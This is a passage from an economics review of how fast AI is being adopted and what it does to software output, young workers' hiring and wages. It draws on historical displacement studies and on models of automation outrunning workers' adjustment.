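| US workers | AI on the job | Published August 2026 | About 55% |

The weighted and unweighted figures for firms come from the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). They differ because large firms have adopted AI first, as large farms did with tractors. Workers also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. In a survey covered by MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of small-business workers said employees trying tools on their own had mostly driven adoption, and 11% credited direction from the organisation.

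Suppose a town has nine shops with five workers each and one factory with 55. Only the factory's manager reports using AI, but 30 factory workers and 10 shop workers use a chatbot. Adoption is then 10% if we count firms, 55% if we weight firms by employment and 40% if we ask workers.

All these figures measure how many users AI has, but many users do little with it. The share of working-age Americans who used AI every day at work rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025, according to Mint. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among small-business workers who use AI, 64% mainly use it for personal tasks such as drafting and summarising, and only 6% use it to automate a process with little human involvement, which is the closest of these uses to automation in the usual sense.

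Capability has grown much faster than adoption. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so the tasks AI could complete became roughly six to eight times as long between November 2025 and October 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by a factor of 1.4. Adoption may have sped up in the summer because the models had improved, but new technologies also tend to spread faster once early users have shown what they are good for.

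### More code than finished software

AI should have changed output in software first, because programmers adopted it early and computers can check much of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. It gave developers AI tools with no spending limit.

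The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased developers' pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

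Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. The developers may have needed that time to learn how to use the tools, but the models also improved over the same months, and the data don't show how much each contributed. AI also helped less with older code. It raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the gain in older projects could be due to chance.

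The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The extra code overloaded reviewers, who each had to handle twice as many requests. People reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, though this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

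Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked developers' output through to the software they release. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

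| Measure of output | Multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human effort. Under the constant-elasticity formula for AI research, with that estimate and equal weights on the two, unlimited AI output would raise the result of a single stage by only 26% unless people also did more.

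Counting releases may understate the gain, since one release can contain more improvements than before, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of them had almost no users. Some of these apps may be poor, and people also have limited time for apps. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might save money without outsiders noticing.

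The company with the doubling target could likewise have doubled its pull requests while improving its products much less. That would fit a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

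### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which handles payroll for other employers. The study followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, divided them into five groups, and measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

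| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs.

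Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022, so the missing jobs equal only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. For these young workers, though, the change is large. Their employment in exposed occupations fell by about 3.2% a year, close to the 3.5% annual decline in American farm work between 1930 and 1970. But farm work shrank as a whole, while total employment in the most exposed occupations has grown.

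Several findings point to AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

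Other findings point away from AI as the cause of the gap. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already changing at different rates before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The exposed occupations also employ many more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. One version of the analysis compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and finds that young workers' employment fell by 18 points more in the most exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, this adjustment would remove part of its real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

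Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Deming, who helps run the survey of workers' AI use, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. Economists at the New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely. The likely reason, according to The Daily Upside, is that managers find it harder to train newcomers they rarely meet. The New York Fed economists also compared younger and older workers in occupations equally exposed to AI and found that the younger ones had still done worse.

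That result shows that something besides exposure to AI has hurt young workers, but it doesn't rule out that AI has hurt them too. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how much people in each occupation work from home, the difference fell only from 18 points to 15. They also found that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had lost just the relative gains they made during the pandemic. The early fall in hiring that Deming describes could therefore be a return to normal, followed by a separate decline.

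Unemployment figures give less support to the idea that AI has already hurt graduates. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when most graduates start looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment where more jobs can be done remotely.

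The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees too, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A weak job market for all young people would explain this better than AI would.

These results are consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. In the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, because their employment in less exposed occupations grew. The household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

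Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Denmark's official records, which cover everyone's pay and hours, to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed measurably. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. The study is good evidence about the chatbots of that period, but it ended before firms widely used coding agents and provides little information about people whom employers never hired.

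AI may well account for part of the fall in entry-level hiring, and this looks more likely than it did a year ago because the gap has widened since 2025. But even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not yet amount to fast automation of the economy.

### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should expect slow adoption. They think AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but that its effects will arrive over decades. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, restates the argument in four stages, using software as his example. Developers first build capable models. Companies then turn the models into products such as coding agents. Early users learn to use these products well, and finally whole organisations and industries adapt to them.

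The fourth stage is the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has hardly begun even in software. If agents could reliably write very large programs, firms might write their own software instead of buying the same product as everyone else, and the software industry would have to find something else to sell. He compares this stage with the slow switch to electric motors in factories, and expects that AI agents will not simply take over human jobs in their current form.

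Narayanan concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because a laboratory can complete only the first stage by itself. If it announced that a model could do all of a lawyer's tasks, someone would still have to build a product that law firms trusted, and courts, insurers and clients would have to accept its work. He says the whole framework holds unless there is a sharp break in AI progress, for example through recursive self-improvement, a possibility he takes seriously.

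Current evidence mostly fits his account. AI has produced many more lines of code but few more releases, and developers at the company with the doubling target needed months to get the full benefit. CBS News cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that found AI lowered manufacturing productivity at first and raised it only later, as firms adapted. But this evidence comes from AI that still needs a lot of human help, so it is a weak basis for predicting the effects of AI that doesn't.

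### Agents that learn the job

A new employee learns a job by reading the files, asking questions and making mistakes, and the firm hardly has to change. Electric motors could not learn how a factory worked, but if AI agents could learn a job as a new employee does, they could take over work that employers had organised for people, and firms could skip much of the fourth stage. Firms could also copy a trained agent instead of training another.

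Agents could also do part of the reorganising. Firms adopt new software slowly partly because they have to connect it to old systems, clean up their records and write new procedures. This is office work, which agents are supposed to be good at. If AI that helps build better AI also produced agents that could do this work, faster AI research would directly speed up adoption. Earlier inventions could not help firms adopt them, so their 40-year delays would be a poor guide to how long AI would take.

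The company with the doubling target gives this argument some support. AI wrote code faster than its human reviewers could check it, so AI reviewers took over much of the checking within months. New firms could also avoid the problem of old systems. AI helped developers much more with newer code, so a company that starts with agents could take customers from an older rival that never reorganises.

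Agents have not yet shown that they can learn a job as a person does. On the ARE-bench tests, several models did much worse when they had to respect earlier decisions, which a new employee would learn to do in the first weeks. The small gain in older code points to the same weakness. Unsettled questions of licensing and liability also cause some delays. A hospital can take on a qualified doctor in weeks because it knows who licensed her and who is liable for her mistakes, but it would need new rules before it could treat an agent the same way.

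The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly agents get better at learning on the job. Researchers could test this by repeating the company study with newer agents. If developers got most of the benefit in the first month rather than the ninth, and gained as much in old code as in new, adoption would be starting to depend less on people and organisations adapting. Employers could then automate work much faster than the Census figures suggest. If the delays didn't shrink as the models improved, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a strong case that better AI alone can't do much to shorten them.

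## What happened to workers displaced in earlier shocks

If careers last 40 years and employers hire nobody new, retirement alone can halve the number of workers in an occupation in about 20 years. The table shows how many people would have to leave in mid-career if the jobs disappeared faster.

| Time in which half the jobs disappear | Original workers who retire | Original workers who have to leave earlier |
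|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | None |
| 10 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 years | 5% | 45% |

Many people also change occupation by choice, so an occupation can shrink faster than the table suggests. An occupation full of young workers has less room to shrink, because few of them are close to retirement. A hiring freeze also hurts young people by keeping them out of the occupation, which may already be happening in the jobs most exposed to AI.

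### What a layoff costs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the classic study of people who lose long-held jobs. It combined earnings histories with information about employers for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms in the early and mid-1980s lost an average of 25% of their earnings per year in the long term.

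Workers' pay began falling before they lost their jobs, so comparing pay just before and after a layoff understates the loss. Suppose a worker's pay falls from its normal $40,000 to $36,000 as the firm cuts hours, and the worker later earns $30,000 in a new job. The full loss is 25%, but measured from just before the layoff it is only 17%.

Even displaced workers who found jobs in similar firms had large earnings losses, which led Jacobson and colleagues to suspect that the old job had some valuable feature they could not identify. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. These workers lost earnings mainly because their hourly pay fell and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the loss arose because their old employers had paid more than others for similar workers.

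How much displaced workers lose in earnings depends heavily on the state of the economy. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records for 1974–2008 to follow men aged 50 or under who had worked for the same employer for at least three years. They counted a man as displaced if he left a firm with at least 50 employees that was cutting 30% or more of its workforce. They added up his lost earnings over 20 years, discounting later losses by 5% a year.

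| National unemployment when the job ended | Total loss, in years of previous earnings | Equivalent steady loss over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 1.4 | About 11% a year |
| Above 8% | 2.8 | About 22% a year |

(The last column spreads the total evenly, although actual losses are usually larger at first.)

American employers laid off about 7% of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many, perhaps most, of those workers suffered little financial hardship. The large losses fall on people who have spent years in one job.

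Age seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age among the long-serving workers they studied. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) cite later research in which displaced Americans aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44. They also cite evidence that workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did.

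### The China shock

When layoffs cluster in one area, displaced workers also compete with their neighbours for the jobs that remain. This happened in parts of the United States after Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Textiles and furniture were among the industries hit hardest, according to Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*.

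In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared local labour markets whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. They estimated that import competition cut the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, or 55% of the total decline of about 2.8 points.

The growth in competition levelled off in 2010, but in 2019 the harder-hit areas still had lower employment rates and lower incomes per person because of the shock. Autor and colleagues found little change in these areas' populations or in their employment outside manufacturing, which suggests that few displaced workers moved to other towns or industries. Low-wage workers lost the most. Cheaper imports helped consumers everywhere, but Autor and colleagues found that average real incomes appeared to have fallen in a substantial fraction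 of local areas, even on generous estimates of that benefit.

In 2025, Autor, Dorn and Hanson published another study, with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, using records that follow individual workers. They found that employment in the affected places more than recovered after 2010, mainly because young people and immigrants took their first American jobs there, often in low-paid services. Few former factory workers moved into the new jobs, so a town's total employment can recover even if the workers who lost their jobs do not.

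Automation may harm a local economy less than imports do, because the firm that automates often stays where it is and may grow. But a worker who loses their job faces much the same job search either way.

### Telephone operators

The best evidence on abrupt automation comes from American telephone exchanges. Operators, almost all of them young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators in over half of the national network with machines that let callers dial for themselves.

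Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate the work of its telephone operators because so much of its business depended on them. But each smaller city typically switched to automated service all at once, and similar cities did so at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

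*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences to measure the effect on workers. Its main sample had 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, and 261 of them had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Only about 2% of young women's jobs were operator jobs, but turnover was so high that the switch may have eliminated what would have been the first job for 10 to 15% of some age groups.

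Feigenbaum and Gross tracked women who were already operators by linking their census records to the next census ten years later. Women often changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find them. They compared operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, and then compared cities that had switched with cities that had not.

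| Outcome ten years later | Effect of the switch on existing operators |
|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely |
| Working at all, if over 25 at the start | About 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if still working | About 10 points more likely |

These averages understate the harm to women who wanted a long career as an operator, because they include many women who would have left anyway. Operators over 25 would have been the most likely to stay without automation, and their employment fell the most. A 1933 Women's Bureau report gives some idea of the first year after operators lost their jobs. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 had returned to the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27 had done neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

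Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became secretaries, typists or food service workers. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that local wages fell significantly. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

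This recovery depended on demand. The loss of operators' jobs seemed to outweigh the growth of other work in cities where demand was weak during the Great Depression, and in cities dominated by manufacturing, which offered young women fewer alternatives.

### Industrial robots

Studies of industrial robots disagree about total employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, using the mix of industries in each area to estimate how many robots its employers had adopted. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

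Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar method in Germany and found no fall in total employment. Robots reduced manufacturing jobs, but growth in services made up for the loss. Workers already in robot-using industries became more likely to stay with their employers, often by taking on different tasks in the same plant. The change mainly affected young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing.

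The difference may be partly due to Germany's long apprenticeships, strong unions and works councils, which give employees a say in company decisions. These may have given firms there more reason to retrain workers than to dismiss them. If so, the same technology can displace different people in different countries. But both results come from comparing places, so they could miss nationwide effects, such as lower prices.

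### Why some transitions wait for a new generation

The German pattern, in which existing workers keep their jobs and new entrants go elsewhere, resembles the way labour moves towards growing occupations more generally. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses census data on men to compare two American transitions, the spread of new manufacturing methods after 1900 and the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980.

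After 1900, employment soon rose in the occupations that benefited from the new methods, and both older and younger workers moved into them. Over 40 years, the employment response was only 21% larger among men under 30 than among older men.

The computer transition was much slower. In the 1980s, pay in occupations that used computers heavily rose quickly relative to pay elsewhere, so employers clearly wanted more workers in them. But employment in these occupations did not grow faster than employment elsewhere until after 2000. Almost all of that growth came from younger workers, and very few older workers moved into these occupations.

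Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the growing jobs resembled other jobs. They scored each occupation on its manual, routine and cognitive tasks. The growing factory occupations involved much the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy in 1900, while the growing computer-based occupations involved a very different mix in 1980. A middle-aged worker moving into a computer-based job would have had to give up much of what he knew, whereas a young worker could learn the new skills before starting a career.

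In German data, older and younger workers in occupations equally exposed to the technology reported similar use of computers and the internet, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that older people were worse with computers. The task comparison is less certain for the earlier period because the researchers had no comprehensive task data from 1900 and assumed that occupations kept roughly the same ranking on each kind of task.

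AI could follow either pattern. People can give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, so many older workers may be able to use them without learning a new profession. But if AI does most office work and the growing jobs are in nursing or electrical work, a 50-year-old office clerk would have as little transferable experience as the older workers of the 1980s. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) warn that AI could widen inequality between generations and slow productivity growth.

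A transition led by young people also requires employers to train them. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior tasks teach workers the skills they need for later, better-paid ones. If AI takes over the junior tasks, fewer people may acquire those skills, even if employers still need experienced workers. Young operators in the 1920s could become typists, but a fall in junior hiring across many office occupations would leave young workers with fewer alternatives.

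### What retraining has achieved

Retraining could help displaced workers without waiting for a new generation, but trials have had mixed results. A large American trial under the Workforce Investment Act, a federal law that funded help for jobseekers, randomly varied the services available to people in 28 areas. Over the next 30 months, people offered training money as well as help from staff did not earn measurably more than people offered only help from staff. The trial was a weak test of training itself, because many people who weren't offered the money still found a course.

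More selective programmes have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials of programmes that prepared low-wage workers for jobs in particular industries, such as information technology and health care. Earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34%. These programmes screened applicants, taught skills that local employers wanted and gave trainees extra support, so the gains might be smaller if governments opened the programmes to everyone.

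Benjamin Hyman studied a federal programme for workers displaced by trade. Some officials approved more applications than others, and workers could not choose who handled their case, so he could compare similar people who did and did not get help. Over ten years, those who retrained earned about $50,000 more in total, but by the end of that period their yearly earnings were no longer higher.

Even a good training course may not fully restore a worker's lost pay. If a layoff cuts a worker's pay from $40,000 to $30,000 and training then raises it by 20%, the worker earns $36,000, still 10% less than before. Few workers in the trials of industry-specific training had been laid off after long careers, so the gain could be smaller for those who have.

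Places on good retraining courses are also limited. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when faster adoption of AI displaces the same number of workers in a shorter time. In the model, retraining programmes can't take them all, and some workers become discouraged and leave the labour force for good.

### Who could adapt to AI

Many of the workers most exposed to AI have advantages that displaced factory workers lacked. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 American occupations, covering 96% of the workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. They gave equal weight to savings, how useful the workers' skills are in other occupations, the density of local employment, and age, with a large share of workers over 55 lowering the score. They compared the scores with an existing estimate of how many of each occupation's tasks AI could help with.

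Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter of scores. Most of them do clerical and administrative work.

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Ability to adapt (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
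| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Receptionists | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Computer systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

Exposed workers score well mostly because they have savings and tend to live near many employers. Both are much more closely linked to exposure than transferable skills are. Savings let people pay their bills during a longer job search, but Manning and Aguirre found limited evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. A displaced marketing manager might get by on savings for a year and still end up earning less.

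The index could also be wrong about skills. It rates an occupation highly if its workers could move to many similar jobs, but AI may be able to do those jobs too. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their approach relies on how past job losses turned out and may fail if AI makes whole sets of skills redundant. The index also describes average workers in an occupation and doesn't predict who will lose their jobs.

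These vulnerable workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. In 90% of American metropolitan and smaller urban areas, they make up between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals. AI might therefore not devastate particular towns as Chinese imports did, but displaced workers would have fewer unaffected places to move to.

### When other employers aren't hiring

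In all these cases, the original shock left much of the economy untouched. Offices were hiring typists when telephone operators lost their jobs, and German services grew as robots reduced factory work. AI could affect many occupations at once, including the office jobs that absorbed displaced workers in the past.

If half of the 6.1 million vulnerable jobs disappeared over ten years, about 1.5 million people would have to leave them before retirement, or 150,000 a year. Those losses would be painful for the workers but small compared with the economy's tens of millions of layoffs a year.

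If half the jobs in the most exposed quarter of the workforce disappeared in five years, about 14 million people would have to leave those jobs before retirement, or 2.8 million a year. For comparison, Davis and von Wachter cite a government survey in which 6.9 million workers with at least three years in their jobs were laid off in 2007–2009, or 2.3 million a year. Some of the 14 million would be newer workers and some would leave by choice, but the job losses would be roughly like the layoffs of the Great Recession lasting for five years, on top of the usual layoffs.

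If AI made automation faster than past technology shifts, workers' past losses would be a poor guide to future ones. A layoff cost workers twice as much when unemployment was above 8%, and even those workers could still expect an economic recovery to create jobs like the ones they had lost.

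## Models of automation that outruns adjustment, and proposed responses

The same amount of automation can do more harm if it happens quickly, because more people are looking for work at once. In a simple model of unemployment, automation displaces a share s of the people in work each year, and displaced workers find new jobs at a rate f. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal:

unemployed share = s / (s + f)

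If f is 0.5 a year, displaced workers take two years on average to find a job. Raising s from 1% to 10% a year then raises the unemployed share from about 2% to 17%, on top of ordinary unemployment.

| Displaced each year (s) | Unemployed share if f = 0.5 | Unemployed share if f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 17% | 29% |

Now suppose AI eliminates 20 of every 100 jobs once, and employers eventually create as many new ones. If the losses are spread over 20 years, about 2 workers in 100 are unemployed at any time. If they occur over two years, about 13 are unemployed at the peak. But if f stays at 0.5, displaced workers still spend an average of two years out of work, so the total is 40 years of lost work in both cases.

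Faster automation increases the total only if it lowers f. It probably would, because vacancies and training places are limited. If f falls to 0.25, the average search takes four years and the total doubles.

### Displaced tasks and new tasks

The flow model assumes that new jobs will appear. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose study of industrial robots found job losses, explain where new jobs come from by treating production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also cuts costs, so firms can produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Restrepo's survey of the evidence finds wide support for the displacement effect.

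Suppose workers receive 60% of national income, and automation cuts their share to 54%. Their total pay falls by 5.5% if output rises by 5%, but grows by 3.5% if output rises by 15%. For the same cut in their share, workers therefore fare worst when automation barely raises productivity.

New tasks can restore labour's share. If they bring it back up from 54% to 57%, total pay hardly changes even when output rises by only 5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo think new tasks have failed to offset automation in recent decades. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) reports their conclusion that automation since the 1980s has worsened inequality and held down wages.

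AI might also do the new tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that people already did. For example, writing instructions for an AI system was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, and reading and judging the answer. If AI can already do all the small tasks in a new job, employers may never need to hire people for it.

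The benefit of a new task depends on how long people keep it. If new tasks equal to 1% of all work appear each year and people keep each one for 40 years, these tasks eventually make up 40% of all work, compared with 5% if people keep each one for only five years. Faster AI progress could shorten that time even if new tasks appeared as often as before.

### Wages on the way to general AI

Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks to model wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and in their model machines steadily become able to do more demanding tasks. The tasks are complements, so producing more requires more of all of them.

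Wages in this model depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. A "machine" here means the capital that can do one worker's job. When machines can do 80% of tasks, they can take over all of that work only if there are at least four machines per worker. With fewer, some people still do work that machines could do, and employers pay them no more than it costs to rent a machine. Workers are interchangeable in the model, so everyone's wage falls to that level. At 90% automation, avoiding this takes nine machines per worker.

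| Scenario | Work left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year but never runs out | Rise almost as fast as output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrinks sharply at first, then slowly | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

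With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages collapse to almost two-thirds below their initial level, and output in the baseline AGI scenario ends up growing by 18% a year. In the last scenario, wages collapse only because automation outruns investment, and they recover once there are enough machines.

Some automation helps workers even in the long run. If people always have some tasks left, the model's parameters imply that wages grow fastest when automation removes 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. At 15% a year wages grow more slowly, and above 18% they collapse. These thresholds depend on the assumption that each machine eventually produces half its own cost in output every year, so they aren't forecasts.

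The model also has no unemployment, because workers switch tasks instantly. Wages collapse even without the delays in the flow model, and adding those delays would make the outcome worse.

In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. In another, AI also automates research, as in the growth models with feedback loops, and technology can improve fast enough for wages to rise again after a collapse. Faster AI research could therefore make wages fall sooner but also help them recover.

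### When compute can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies the long-run outcome of such an economy. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work that must expand for the economy to keep growing "bottleneck" work, and gives energy production and science as possible examples. He calls other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, "supplementary".

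In this model, compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Wages stay above zero because compute is still scarce. But if the compute needed to do an accountant's job rents for $30,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. People may also keep doing supplementary work, but the same limit applies to their pay.

Wages then stop rising with the economy. If people and compute each produce half of output, and compute grows tenfold while human work stays the same, labour's share falls from 50% to 9%. As compute keeps growing, the share approaches zero.

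Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers earn at least as much in total as before AGI, though individual workers can still lose. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they did before. They would earn their old wages there, so workers in a competitive market outside the zone must earn at least as much in total.

This differs from Korinek and Suh's result because their workers start out with machines that AGI makes much more expensive to rent. People in the zone could not afford the equipment that made their old wages possible. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs scarce inputs other than compute and skill, though he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them.

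The effect on wages also depends on what limits progress toward AGI. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and some workers' wages drop suddenly. A software feedback loop could lead to either case. It could produce capable AI before there are enough chips to run it widely, which would slow automation, but more efficient algorithms would also let each chip do more work.

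### Why firms may automate too fast

Even if automation eventually makes everyone richer, firms may adopt it too quickly. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue that this can happen because displaced workers find new work slowly and can't borrow much while they look.

Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but raises her income by $11,000 next year. If she can borrow at 5% interest, she gains about $480 in today's money. If she can't borrow, she may need money so badly now that she would give up $1.30 next year to have a dollar today. In that case, she loses the equivalent of about $1,540 today.

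Beraja and Zorzi explain that automation lowers displaced workers' incomes early on, when they can't borrow. Firms decide how fast to automate using market interest rates, which don't reflect these workers' need for money during that period. A government could therefore improve efficiency by slowing automation, even if it had no wish to redistribute income.

In their calibrated model, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation helps even when social insurance is generous. The policy is temporary because it is no longer needed once the displaced generation has found new work or retired, which takes about 40 years. They modelled automation in general, so the 4% figure may not apply to AI.

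### Taxes, demand, inequality and bargaining power

The effect on tax revenue is the easiest to calculate. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026) reports estimates by the research organisation RAND, which modelled a 10% shock to American employment. The table shows the change in federal revenue as a share of GDP.

| | Displaced workers find new jobs | They find no new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies charge monopoly prices | +1.0% | −1.3% |
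| Competition drives AI prices down to cost | +0.7% | −1.6% |

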